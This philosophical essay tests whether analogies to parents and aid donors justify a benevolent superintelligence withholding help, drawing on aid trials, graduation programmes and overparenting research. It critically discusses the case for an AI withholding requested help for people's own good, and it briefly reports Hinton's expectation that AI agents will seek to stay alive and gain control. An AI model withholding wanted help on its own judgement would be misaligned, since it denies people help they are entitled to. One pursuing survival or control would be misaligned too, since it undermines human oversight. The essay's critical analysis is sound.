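# Where parenting and aid analogies fail for a permanently superior helper

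## The argument from parenting and aid to superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI that thinks far better than humans do in almost every area that matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this usual definition in 2014, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) repeats it. Much of the writing on the subject concerns the harm that such an AI might do, but some writers suppose that it means well and ask how much it should do for people. One answer, based on an analogy with parents and aid donors, is that it should do less than it could. Parents let children struggle with tasks that the parents could finish in seconds, and aid donors sometimes decline to run a service so that the people who use it learn to run it.

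Restraint is withholding help that one could give, for the sake of the recipient's self-reliance or agency. Paternalism is substituting one's own judgement for another person's about their good, without their consent. Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for it: an act or omission interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare. Since omissions count, restraint can be paternalistic. Suppose a superintelligence withheld a cure only so that human medicine could mature, and nobody had agreed to wait. The second and third conditions would hold. The first would hold only if leaving people alone can count as interfering with them, which is much less clear.

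Extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had matured further. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposes what a benevolent superintelligence should aim at. Arbital's online entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because your friend would have asked for it if they had seen what you saw. The word "coherent" limits the proposal to wishes that most people would share once extrapolated. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might still differ on pizza toppings, so the AI should leave those alone.

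### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Too much help weakens the people who receive it.
2. Good parents and good donors therefore hold back some of the help they could give.
3. A benevolent superintelligence would stand to humanity as parents stand to children and donors to the people they aid.
4. So a benevolent superintelligence should hold back some of the help it could give.

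According to the argument from parenting and aid, a superintelligence should hold back even on problems that it could solve immediately and well. This conflicts with a plan that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes as tempting: align superintelligence, so that it reliably pursues the goals people intend, then rely on it to solve everything else. The paper also has reservations about this plan, but they are about timing. Some challenges will arrive before a superintelligence can help with them, and some solutions need an early start, such as those that are possible only while nobody yet knows who will hold power afterwards.

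Premise 1 is nearly empty as stated, because any help that weakened someone would count as "too much". A more substantive version is that some help solves a person's present problem but leaves them less able to solve the next one. The economist David Ellerman calls help that undercuts people's capacity to help themselves "unhelpful help". *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) describes how AI could have this effect. People change what they learn, practise and rely on once an AI system is available, so its earlier deployments partly shape the abilities people have when it is next deployed. The paper's example is students who think with an AI tutor. It adds that tests which score a human and an AI together cannot detect this change. The joint score can stay high while the human's share of the skill shrinks.

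That is a good reason to think that help affects ability, but it doesn't show whether help strengthens or weakens it. The same paper distinguishes tools that give people more options from tools that make decisions for them, and only the second kind fits premise 1.

The "therefore" in premise 2 requires that parents hold back help because doing so will make the child more able, but parents also hold back for other reasons, such as tiredness and fairness between siblings. They are selective too, and a mother who leaves her son to struggle with long division would still help him if he had pneumonia. In the familiar cases, restraint covers tasks where failure does little harm and practice builds ability, and anyone who applies the same restraint to superintelligence must apply the same limit. So even if the argument shows that a superintelligence should leave humans some problems, it doesn't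 show that cancer should be one of them.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which groups together two different relationships. A child lacks abilities, while an adult who receives aid may lack only money or equipment and was already running a household before the donor arrived. Parents also have recognised authority over their children, while a donor has none over the adults it aids, even if its money buys influence. Parents and donors both have greater means than the recipient and, in the good cases, good will. A benevolent superintelligence would have both too, but the premise assumes without argument that these shared features are what make restraint right.

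### Who argues in this way

The writers who come closest to the argument each supply a part of it. One online advocate of the parental picture arrived at it by elimination. "Coach", "assistant" and "tool" suit systems at or below human level. "Oracle" and "genie" suggest something too passive, and possibly too willing to go along with malicious or ill-informed requests. A parent with a child seemed to get the balance of power right, and the advocate lists five likenesses in its favour:

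- Parents look after children and also value their agency, which children need in order to grow.
- They provide protected surroundings in which a child can experiment and make small mistakes without catastrophe.
- They give support and slowly remove it as competence grows.
- They help a child to form an identity of its own, and respect it when the child's values differ from theirs.
- They put the child's life before their own, or at least an aligned AI should.

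The advocate advises future superintelligences to give people room to fail, as long as they don't get hurt or lose heart, and to let them pursue what they want even when it looks silly for a while. They should also be patient, because the relationship will be a long one. The advocate reverses the more common image, in which humanity is the parent and AI the child, arguing that it makes the replacement of humans seem natural. In the reversed picture, a flourishing humanity succeeds today's humanity, and AI is the parent of that world.

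The author offers all this as a riff and asks readers for disanalogies, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished theory. The first and third similarities explicitly depend on growth, and the author expects human agency to increase as civilisation matures. The list does not cover how far civilisation can mature or who decides when it has matured enough. Teachers face a smaller version of this problem when they give students temporary support ("scaffolding") and gradually withdraw it ("fading"). According to *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026), both human educators and AI tutors have trouble judging when to withdraw it.

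Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, is the most prominent person to use the parent analogy, though he uses it for another purpose. Sasha Rogelberg's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* (2025) reports on a talk Hinton gave at a conference in Las Vegas that August. Hinton expects AI agents to quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and gaining control. He wants developers to give them something like a mother's instinct, because a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one. He wants AI to care for people as a mother does, which doesn't involve holding back help, since parents do nearly everything for a baby and begin to hold back only as it grows. His view therefore lends some support to premise 3 but none to the conclusion.

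Some objections to Hinton's proposal bear more directly on the conclusion. TechCentral.ie reported that Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher and a friend of Hinton's, publicly disagreed with him and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A commenter in the forum thread *If you want a picture of the future, imagine a chancla stomping* (a chancla is a slipper that Latin American mothers proverbially use to discipline children) argued that a mother-like AI would bring some subjugation and literal infantilisation even if engineers built it exactly as planned, and that this seems a poor way for a species to spend its entire future. The length of the arrangement matters as much as its kind, since treating a baby as a baby is no insult, because the baby will soon grow up.

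Nate Soares (2023), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also defends restraint, but without the analogy to parents. When he says that most large problems would be easier to fix with superintelligent friends, people often object that a life without problems would be rather terrible, since overcoming obstacles is part of the fun. In *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, Soares says they are completely right. He thinks an AI that aggressively solved everyone's problems and handed over whatever anyone asked for could destroy all the value in the future. He guesses that a good future would leave people with real decisions, real consequences, chances to fail and obstacles to overcome, but that senseless death would end and a brief lapse of judgement would no longer bring horrific, irreversible results. He regards this as a long-term aim that nobody should attempt with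 the first such AI they build.

A parent lets a child struggle now so that the child will manage later, whereas Soares wants obstacles to remain because he thinks a life that contains them is better to live. That could be true even if humans never came any closer to the AI's abilities. His argument would still hold if all three premises above were false.

It supports a narrower restraint, though. A reader commenting below the post separated problems people tackle for the sake of the solution from those they tackle for the sake of the problem, and observed that no sane person would refuse to push a button that eliminated cancer forever, however inspiring the effort to cure it. But the same reader worried that problems absorb people more when a great deal depends on them, so a superintelligence that removed the grave problems and left the puzzles might find that it had made the puzzles less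 absorbing too. I find no easy answer to that worry in Soares's reply.

Yudkowsky's essay lists teaching by restraint as one of several options for a helper. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but his helper knows that the diamond is in box B. The helper could advise Fred to ask for B, let him look inside, simply hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into A, or let Fred make his own mistake so that he takes more care over future boxes. Yudkowsky does not recommend the last option. He uses the example to show that giving Fred what he literally asked for isn't really helping him. Learning to take more care is useful only if Fred will face more boxes without a helper who knows where the diamond is, and a superintelligence that stayed at hand would usually know.

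*Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the same problem for AI systems in general. It asks when an AI may resist what a person says they want, for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. The paper leaves both questions open and holds that neither has a purely technical answer.

### How to test the analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument from analogy as one that cites accepted similarities between two things to support the conclusion that they share a further similarity. The accepted similarities usually give the conclusion some support but don't make it certain. In its simplest form, the argument is that a familiar case has features A, B, C and D, and a new case has A, B and C, so the new case probably has D too.

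An argument from analogy that only counts likenesses supports far too many conclusions. Parents know more than their children, love them, and set their bedtimes. A benevolent superintelligence would know more than humans and care about them, but it doesn't follow that it should set their bedtimes. We need to identify the feature that the conclusion depends on. If parents may set bedtimes because small children can't yet judge how much sleep they need, then the new case must share that feature, however many other likenesses it has. The same applies to the five likenesses between a superintelligence and a good parent. A sixth would help only if it were the feature that makes restraint right.

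Whether a difference between two cases matters can depend on the conclusion being drawn. Dedre Gentner's article *Analogy* (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, 2025) defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds between different things, whether or not the things resemble each other. An inference drawn from an analogy must fit that system of relations, must not contradict what is already known about the new case and, where there is a goal, should be relevant to it. The philosopher Paul Thagard, whose criticism of Hinton is cited by TechCentral.ie, points out that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. This is a serious problem for Hinton, whose argument needs the instinct to exist, but it doesn't affect the argument about restraint, which assumes a benevolent superintelligence from the start.

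Yudkowsky applies much the same test to a rule of ordinary friendship. He says a friend should not act on a guess about your deeper wishes beyond the point where you would readily agree, because humans guess badly and have an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". (He notes that society makes an exception for parents and children, and calls that exception dangerous.) He declines to apply the rule unchanged to a powerful genie because genies are not human. A superintelligence might still have those two failings, but he is right to look for the reason behind the rule and then check whether it applies to the new case.

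A father could tie his five-year-old daughter's shoelaces in five seconds, but he waits ten minutes while she struggles with them. Most people would say he is right to wait. We can find out why by changing one feature of the story at a time.

Suppose that he will be beside her every morning for the rest of her life, glad to tie the laces. Much of the point of waiting goes, because she was learning to manage without him. Or suppose that a condition of her hands means she will never tie a bow. A father who still waits is being cruel, or at best wasting her morning, and a sensible one buys shoes with straps. (She never had to become as quick as he is. Tying well enough to keep the shoe on would do.)

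If a father still decides on which mornings his thirty-five-year-old daughter gets help, he may be right about what is good for her, but the decision stopped being his long ago. Her wishes also matter. Holding back is easy to defend if she says "Let me do it," and might be if she thanks him ten years later, but it is much harder to defend if she pleads for help and he ignores her.

In the final case, self-fastening shoes are free and everybody else wears them, but a father hides his daughter's pair in a cupboard so that she will practise tying laces. She still learns something, but she now has laces to tie only because he hid the other shoes.

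A superintelligence that held back help for a parent's reasons would have to meet the same conditions: a handover lies ahead, the recipients can catch up far enough, the helper's authority has limits, the recipients consent, and the difficulty is real.

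## Why parents and donors hold back

Parents and donors have at least six reasons to hold back help. A father who waits while his daughter ties her laces might say that she needs the practice, that he won't always be there, or that he has her brother to dress. A donor that declines to repair a village pump could give much the same reasons. Each reason depends on different facts, so a helper can lose one and keep the others, even though people tend to group them under a phrase such as "helping people to help themselves".

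### Six reasons for restraint

Parents and donors hold back partly because help can take the place of the practice that builds skill. A mother who does her son's fractions for him gets the homework right but leaves him unable to do fractions. Ellerman (2007) argues in *Helping self-help* that outside technicians should train local people to do a job, even if the locals do it poorly at first, because technicians who do it well themselves may leave behind nobody who can. He adds that the locals must have some way of learning from their poor work. This reason for holding back therefore assumes that recipients can improve by trying, that help would replace the trying, and that the skill will be worth having.

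Most parents die before their children do. Donors leave too, often for reasons that have little to do with the people they aid. American aid to Western Europe after the Second World War, for example, wound down partly because of the demands of the Korean War. If help is going to stop, recipients need another way to manage, and they should find it while the helper can still step in. This reason for holding back depends on the help ending or breaking down while the need continues, not on the help doing harm while it lasts. A reliable replacement for the helper would solve the problem as well as self-reliance would.

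Help is also scarce. A health worker who spends the morning with one family can't spend it with another, and the money for a second pump in one village could buy a first pump in the next. Scarcity probably explains many refusals, but it isn't strictly a reason for restraint, because the refusal isn't for the recipient's sake. A donor may still say that recipients "need to stand on their own feet" because that sounds better than admitting there is nothing left to give.

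Helpers should sometimes hold back because they don't know enough. Ellerman (2025), in *External Assistance to Autonomy*, uses Albert Hirschman's term "visiting-economist syndrome" for the habit of prescribing a remedy after little contact with the people it is meant to help. This reason for restraint assumes that recipients know something important about their situation that the helper doesn't. It is a good objection to confident, unrequested help, but a much weaker one to help that people request. Ellerman quotes Fritz Schumacher's advice to donors to find out what people are trying to do and help them do it better.

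People with generous insurance may take fewer precautions, which economists call moral hazard. Ellerman thinks aid can have the same effect, because people who can count on a rescue do less to avoid needing one. This is a reason to hold back only if recipients make less effort when they expect help, and the lost effort was worth something. Washing machines ended a huge amount of scrubbing, and hardly anyone thinks people's character declined as a result. Lost effort is a real loss if a needed skill goes with it, if the help might stop, if somebody else has to pay, or if the effort was worth making for its own sake. So the worry about effort usually depends on one of the other reasons for holding back.

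The last reason is that doing things oneself has value and earns respect. In the late nineteenth century the American industrialist George Pullman built a town for his workers, with a gymnasium, libraries, schools and parks, and required them to live there and pay him rent. When he cut their wages but not their rents during a depression, they went on strike, and their ingratitude baffled him. The Chicago reformer Jane Addams compared him to King Lear. He had decided what his workers needed by consulting his own wishes, and had missed their need to run their own lives. The philosopher John Dewey, who admired her essay, held that trying to make people happy without freeing their own powers harms them.

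The worth of doing something yourself is separate from the respect others show by letting you do it. If you cut up a healthy adult's dinner for her, you insult her, even if she has never taken any satisfaction in cutting up food. And a man may love building his own furniture without feeling that a shop insults him by selling chairs. Either consideration can be a reason to hold back even when the help is excellent, as Pullman's libraries may have been.

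### Help that defeats its own aim

Donors who accept all this usually conclude that they should give help that makes people independent. Ellerman thinks this is much harder than it sounds, and calls the difficulty the fundamental conundrum of assistance. Suppose a helper wants the recipients (Ellerman calls them "doers") to run their own affairs for their own reasons. If the help makes a large difference, the result is partly the helper's work. The more the help achieves directly, the more it takes over the activity the helper hoped to encourage. But if the recipients have done it themselves, it's unclear what the help was for.

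The philosopher Gilbert Ryle raised the same puzzle about teaching when he asked how a teacher can conscript a pupil into volunteering. He answered that no teacher can. He thought we half feel that teachers must do this only because we picture teaching as pumping facts into pupils' ears.

The conundrum is much stronger as a point about motives than as a point of logic. As logic, it rules out too much, since teachers do turn out pupils who think for themselves, and a woman who drives to work on a public road still gets herself to work. To show the point about motives, Ellerman imagines a parent who gives a daughter at college $100, when the bus to visit her aunt and uncle costs $50. If the parent sets no conditions and she makes the trip, she already wanted to go and lacked only the fare. If the parent makes the trip a condition, the parent has also supplied some of her motive.

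So a helper can supply means and leave motives alone. Ellerman recommends this, which he calls the indirect approach, but he thinks it soon gets complicated. A foundation that pays for whatever local people already want to do can succeed at first. But once word spreads that money is available, people start to devise projects to attract it.

In one of the two forms of unhelpful help that Ellerman describes, helpers *override* people by deciding what they should do and using rewards and penalties to make them do it. He calls this social engineering, and pictures the recipients in a maze while the helper gives directions from a helicopter above. His aid example comes from Hirschman, who wrote about donors that give a government money in return for policies the donors favour. The government keeps its doubts to itself during the negotiations, so the donor believes that both sides agree. Later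 the government implements the policies half-heartedly or sabotages them, and relations deteriorate. Hirschman wanted donors to keep their policy advice separate from their money.

Helpers *undercut* people when they give them, perhaps inadvertently, a reason to go on needing help. Ellerman calls this benevolent aid. He mainly criticizes long-running relief, because giving people aid for being in need rewards them for staying in need. Robert Marjolin, whom Ellerman describes as the French architect of the Marshall Plan, made a similar point in a 1952 memo. He wrote that American aid had been necessary, but that the idea that Europe could always call on it was "destructive of willpower" and made governments less likely to stick to the difficult policies that would let them pay their own way.

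Marjolin was one official giving an opinion, and Ellerman's later paper calls the same Marshall Plan perhaps the most successful example of development assistance in modern history. The two judgements are compatible, because Marjolin was complaining about aid that people expected to continue. Ellerman does not object to short-term relief after a disaster. He also accepts that handing something over can work for a few narrow tasks, such as vaccinating children, but he thinks aid agencies treat these rare cases as typical.

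Overriding and undercutting have different remedies. A helper who has been overriding people should stop giving orders but could keep giving as much money. A helper who has been undercutting them needs to change what the money rewards. Ellerman suggests that recipients match the donor's funds or pay for the first stage of a project themselves, which would work like co-payments and deductibles in insurance. Only undercutting is much of a reason to give less, and even then he considers giving nothing an extreme that gives up the benefits of help along with the hazard.

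He also believes the gap in wealth or power between helper and recipient matters. He admires a volunteer named Eugster, who helped a Black community near her home to organise itself and withdrew whenever people seemed to be acting to please her. The work was slow and full of pitfalls, even though she brought no money. He thinks that if she had also had a large advantage in wealth or power, she would have found it nearly impossible to avoid overriding or undercutting them.

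All this explains how help could weaken people. Ellerman's evidence that it usually does is less convincing. He points out that East Asia developed with little involvement from the official aid agencies, while Africa got much of their attention and did badly. But agencies go where people are poorest, as doctors go where people are ill, so the same pattern could appear even if aid did a fair amount of good. A better test compares similar people who did and didn't get help. Economists have now done this in many randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets help.

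### Does money make people work less?

Cash is the simplest test of whether help makes people work less, because it need not come with coaching or instructions. In *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024) pooled 115 studies of 72 randomised programmes that gave people money and required nothing in return, across 34 low- and middle-income countries. For a transfer of median size, the share of people in the labour force rose by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of 1.7 to 5.2. Hours of work hardly changed, with an estimated increase of 0.3 hours a week and a range that included zero. Income rose by about $1.40 a month for every $100 received.

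The size of the rise in participation is doubtful because it is based on 17 estimates, and two very large ones from a single Nigerian programme push it up. But if aid bred dependence, participation should have fallen, and there is no sign that it did. An earlier paper, *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2015), reanalysed seven trials of government cash programmes in six developing countries and found no systematic evidence that the money discouraged work. So for poor countries, the common belief that cash makes people idle is wrong on average.

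Crosta and colleagues suggest that money might lead people to work more because poor households may need some before they can look for a job, keep one or set up a business. In their data, people moved from wage jobs to self-employment, mostly outside farming. For example, someone who wants to sell cloth but can't afford any stock is already trying to help herself, and the money lets her buy it.

A more direct test of dependence is whether people are worse off after the money stops than people who never received it. Crosta and colleagues found that households whose regular payments had ended still consumed more than comparison households, and had about $26 more in assets for every $100 they had received. The asset figure comes from only four programmes, and few studies of any kind followed people for longer than four years.

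Results from the United States are less favourable to cash transfers. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 people on low incomes in two states who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent. It also reduced labour market participation by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week, and partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Of all uses of time, leisure increased the most. The researchers looked for less obvious benefits, such as better jobs after a longer search, and found none, though younger participants may have got a little more education.

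In other American trials, the effect of a guaranteed income on employment differed with the size of the trial. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a 2026 working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, covers 30 randomised pilots with published results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest pilots, which had more than half of all the recipients, they lowered it by an average of 3.2 points. The large pilots deserve more weight because many of the small ones lost track of a substantial share of their participants. But even the best of the large pilots took place during or soon after the COVID-19 pandemic, so the figure may not apply to a permanent scheme.

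The American evidence partly supports the worry about effort, because participants worked modestly less. But the fall was small for a payment of this size. Participants earned about 16 cents less for every dollar they received. Working less also isn't the same as becoming dependent. A lottery winner may drop a shift because she can afford to, and still be able to do her job. To show dependence, a study would need to find that people were less able or less willing to earn after the payments ended.

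These trials also don't fully test Ellerman's undercutting. He objects to aid that rewards people for staying in need, and a one-off grant doesn't do this, because the recipient keeps it however well she does. His objection applies much better to means-tested benefits, which shrink as earnings rise. Vivalt and colleagues take it as established that people cut their hours or earnings to keep such benefits. They also cite a South African study in which working-age adults worked much less once someone in their household began to draw a pension. So some aid does reduce work, and its terms seem to matter at least as much as the amount.

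### Graduation programmes

"Graduation" programmes can show what happens when a helper sets out to make people self-reliant, which cash trials can't. The Bangladeshi organisation BRAC designed the original, and governments and charities have since run versions in at least 75 countries. A very poor household chooses a productive asset, usually livestock, from a list. It also gets training, regular visits from a field officer, food or cash for some months so that nobody has to sell or eat the animals, and usually a savings account. The support stops after about two years.

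Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (*A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor*, 2015) ran randomised trials of this package with 10,495 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. They surveyed people when the programme ended and again about a year later. The table gives the average differences between households randomly given a place in the programme and those that weren't. Some differences are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much households in the comparison group vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small difference. Dollar amounts are adjusted for local prices.

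| Outcome | When the programme ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | +0.12 SD | +0.12 SD |
| Food security | +0.11 SD | +0.11 SD |
| Household and productive assets | +0.26 SD | +0.25 SD |
| Income and revenue | +0.38 SD | +0.27 SD |
| Work per adult per day | +17.5 minutes | +11.2 minutes |
| Savings | +$151 | +$75 |
| Mental health | +0.10 SD | +0.07 SD |

The gains were modest. At the end of the programme, consumption per person was about $4.55 a month higher than the comparison group's $78.80. But people worked more while they had help, and were still working more a year after it stopped. If two years of livestock, stipends and home visits had made them less willing to work, the working time in the table should have fallen.

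Many of the programmes made saving compulsory in the first year, a mild form of overriding people's choices. Ellerman predicts that people who change their behaviour only to get aid won't keep it up. A year after the programme, half of the extra savings had gone, as he might expect, but the other half remained even though saving was no longer required. Some of that may reflect higher incomes. He also calls the "big push" schemes of the major aid agencies unhelpful "on a grand scale", and a graduation programme is a big push for a single household. Perhaps it works better because it is smaller, since a field officer can check whether one family's goats are alive more easily than anyone can plan a national economy.

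Field officers don't see everything. In Honduras most households received chickens, many of which died of disease. By the second survey those households had fewer assets than the comparison group. In the Indian trial about a third of the selected households turned the offer down. Some had heard a false rumour that the organisation wanted to convert them to Christianity. Some wives feared that their husbands would mishandle the animals and that they would lose face in the village. A wife could foresee such mishandling more easily than a visiting official could, so these refusals give some support to the view that helpers misunderstand, and they also show the value of letting people refuse an offer.

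A year is a short time to judge self-reliance, and longer studies disagree about how long the advantage lasts. Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma (2021), in *Long-Term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra-Poor Program*, followed Indian households for ten years. Gains grew for the first seven years and lasted to the end, when consumption was 0.6 SD higher and income 0.3 SD higher, partly because people had moved away to better-paid jobs. *The Fading Treatment Effects of a Multifaceted Asset-Transfer Program in Ethiopia* found that the advantage had shrunk after seven years. The recipients had not slid back, and the main cause seems to be that the comparison households had improved.

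Thinner aid programmes seem to leave people poorer, which suggests that help in itself does not weaken them. *Can simpler, cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver* (Leight, Gilligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a poverty graduation programme in rural Ethiopia with smaller cash transfers and lighter support. Savings and livestock income rose a little, but consumption and food security showed no lasting improvement. *Group versus Individual Coaching for Rural Social Protection Programs* (Beam, Brune and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier trials and reports that the benefits tended to fade when programmes left out coaching.

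Beam and colleagues ran trials in Uganda, the Philippines and Bangladesh comparing coaching in people's homes with coaching in groups. They detected no difference in the economic results, and group coaching cost 15 to 20 per cent less. A donor with a fixed budget therefore has a good reason to stop home visits, but that reason is scarcity and has nothing to do with anyone's character.

None of these trials included households that kept their field officer and stipend permanently. They show that two years of generous help can leave people doing more for themselves, but not whether ending the help benefited them. Households with permanent support might have done even better, or worse.

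### Overparenting

It would be unethical to assign children at random to smothering parents, so the evidence on families is weaker. Most of it comes from surveys on "overparenting" or "helicopter parenting", which means hovering around children and solving their problems for them. *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms* (Zhang and Ji, 2023) combined 52 studies of 20,357 sons and daughters, whose average age was about 20. More overparenting went with more depression (a correlation of 0.15), more anxiety (0.14) and more internalising symptoms (0.19), a broader group of inward-directed problems. A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in overparenting account for about 2 per cent of the differences in depression.

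A newer analysis, *Alternation of Love and Hate among Parents and Offspring* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), included Chinese-language research and found similar results. Across 44 studies, overparenting had correlations of 0.16 with anxiety and 0.20 with depression. The relationship is probably real but weak, and its cause is hard to establish. About 83 per cent of the studies that Hu and colleagues coded took all their measurements at one time, so they can't show whether the overparenting or the distress came first. Parents may well hover because their child is already anxious. Zhang and Ji cite a study in which young adults' distress predicted later overparenting, so at least some of the influence seems to run from child to parent.

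The surveys that link overparenting to bad outcomes also don't show how much help is too much, because researchers define overparenting as involvement that is inappropriate for the child's stage of development, which makes it excessive by definition. The definition also combines help with control. A mother who solves her daughter's problems and a mother who forbids her daughter to solve them herself can both score highly. The harm might come from what Ellerman calls overriding, in which case the mother should stop giving orders but could go on helping as much as before.

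Some findings fit that reading. Hu and colleagues describe studies from East Asia in which heavy parental involvement was associated with fewer depressive symptoms and greater life satisfaction, perhaps because the children saw it as ordinary family support. They also cite American research in which grown children who received a lot of parental support reported greater well-being. The same amount of help may affect people differently depending on whether they feel supported or managed.

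Depression and anxiety are also only indirect evidence about skill, and building skill is the usual reason for letting a child struggle. *Parenting in Overdrive* (McCoy, Dimler and Rodrigues, 2024) provides more direct evidence from 53 studies. Young adults with helicopter parents had less confidence in their own abilities and were worse at regulating themselves, with small to moderate effects. One would expect this if help had replaced practice, but cause and effect are uncertain here too, since parents may step in more often for a child who copes badly.

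The parenting research is consistent with the belief that too much help weakens children, but doesn't establish it. It also isn't very relevant to the father and the shoelaces, because most of the people studied were young adults, and having a hovering parent is different for them than for a small child. The aid trials are better evidence, and those in poor countries mostly contradict the belief that help creates dependence.

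### What each reason assumes

The trials and surveys are mainly about practice and effort. Whether a helper will leave, and how much it gives up by helping, depends on the particular helper. A trial could show how much people mind when they can't do things for themselves, but no trial could settle how much it matters that they do.

| Reason for holding back | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Practice builds skill | The recipient can improve by trying, help would replace the trying, and the skill will be worth having |
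| The helper will die, leave or fail | The help will stop or break down while the need goes on, and nothing else will take its place |
| Help is scarce | Helping one person leaves less help for others |
| The helper misunderstands the recipient's situation | The recipient knows something important that the helper doesn't know and won't find out |
| Reliable help dulls effort | People who expect help do less, and the effort they drop was worth making |
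| Doing things oneself has worth and commands respect | A person's own activity matters apart from its results, or unwanted help treats a capable person as incapable |

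## Help that is meant to end

When a father waits while his daughter ties her shoelaces, she loses ten minutes that morning, but she will be able to dress herself on the mornings when he isn't there. The benefit comes at handover, when the helper's task and authority pass to the recipient. Two of the six reasons for holding back depend heavily on handover, namely that practice builds skill and that helpers eventually leave.

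### Support that fades

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, introduced the word "scaffolding" for the help a tutor gave small children who were building a pyramid out of wooden blocks. With this help, a child could finish a task she couldn't do alone, though she still did most of the work. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, sorts the tutor's help into two kinds. One is narrowing the task and drawing attention to the parts that matter, and the other is demonstrating better ways of doing it. The tutor keeps checking what the child can now manage and adjusts the help accordingly. As the child improves, the tutor does less, until the child builds the pyramid by herself.

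Pea treats this fading as part of the definition of scaffolding. He calls support that never fades "distributed intelligence", because the ability to do the job then belongs to the person and the support together, and he doesn't regard it as failed teaching. People could not do many kinds of modern work, such as weather forecasting, without computers, and he thinks fading is out of the question for those.

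Teachers usually hold back because they plan to eventually stop helping. A tutor who was going to sit beside a child for life might sensibly settle into a partnership in which one places the blocks and the other says where they go.

Fading also gives helpers a reason to hold back that has little to do with practice, which is to find out what the learner can do alone. Performance with support can look like skill. Pea mentions Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up subtle cues from his owner, and he worries that students who use software to produce well-formed scientific explanations may be parroting the form. The obvious test is to take the software away for an afternoon. The psychologist Ann Brown and her colleagues developed a gentler one, in which the tester gives a learner one hint after another and counts how many she needs. A helper has to run some test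 like this before leaving, but has much less need for one if they intend to stay.

### Graduating from aid

Donors also use a form of fading. The International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that serves the poorest countries, gives grants and very cheap loans. A World Bank paper calls it a "transitional instrument" from which most countries should eventually graduate. A country normally qualifies if its income per person is below a threshold ($1,325 in the year to June 2026) and it couldn't keep up payments on new loans at market interest rates.

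The World Bank's *IDA20 Mid-Term Review* (2023) describes how lending terms get stricter as a country's position improves. The poorest countries receive grants, or interest-free loans that they repay over 38 to 50 years. Countries above the threshold pay some interest and have less time to repay. Those that can carry part of their debt on ordinary terms borrow from both IDA and the Bank's main lending arm. Past graduates spent about six years at that stage before leaving IDA. No formula sets the timetable. To graduate, a country must be able to pay its way, but it isn't expected to be as rich as the donors.

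South Korea is the standard success story for aid. *Moving away from aid* (Calleja and Prizzon, 2019) reports that aid amounted to about 74 per cent of government revenue and 85 per cent of imports between 1953 and 1961. The World Bank's first operation there was a $17 million IDA loan for the railways in 1962, and by 1973 Korea needed no more IDA help, according to the Bank's *Korea Week 2015 Highlights Korea Development Experience* (2015), though Calleja and Prizzon put the exit in 1971. By 1977 Korea was paying into IDA. Its GDP per person rose from $158 in 1960 to $32,254 in 2022 (World Bank, 2024).

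Korea received about $13 billion in aid between 1945 and 1995, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It came off the international list of countries eligible for aid in 2000, and in 2010 it joined the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, the main group of donor governments. In 2025 Korea gave $3.9 billion, the 14th-largest amount on the committee, although the OECD notes that the Korean government has announced considerable cuts for 2026.

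American aid gave Koreans skills as well as money. In the 1950s American officials ran the office that coordinated aid, and Washington made many of the important decisions. But at one point the office employed 900 Koreans, who were learning how to manage an economy. From 1961 a Korean agency, the Economic Planning Board, took charge of incoming aid, and eventually it could turn down American advice.

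It is less clear that anyone's restraint produced this. Aid to Korea quadrupled between 1967 and 1972, from about $600 million a year to $2.4 billion, so a good part of the country's economic take-off happened while aid was increasing. Aid then fell by 90 per cent in seven years, but by the mid-1970s official loans on harder terms exceeded $2 billion a year. The United States had cut its aid earlier, in large part because of its own budget.

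Other evidence from Korea does favour restraint. K-Developedia's *Korea's Experience as an Aid Recipient* explains that in the 1950s the government kept its currency overvalued to get as much as possible out of aid and imports, which discouraged the export industries that later made the country rich. This is close to what Ellerman means by undercutting. Calleja and Prizzon also link a major tax reform in 1965 partly to falling foreign aid, so losing some aid seems to have prompted some effort. It is doubtful how far this applies to other countries. Calleja and Prizzon stress that Korea had advantages nobody can copy, including favourable trade rules and its importance to the United States in the Cold War.

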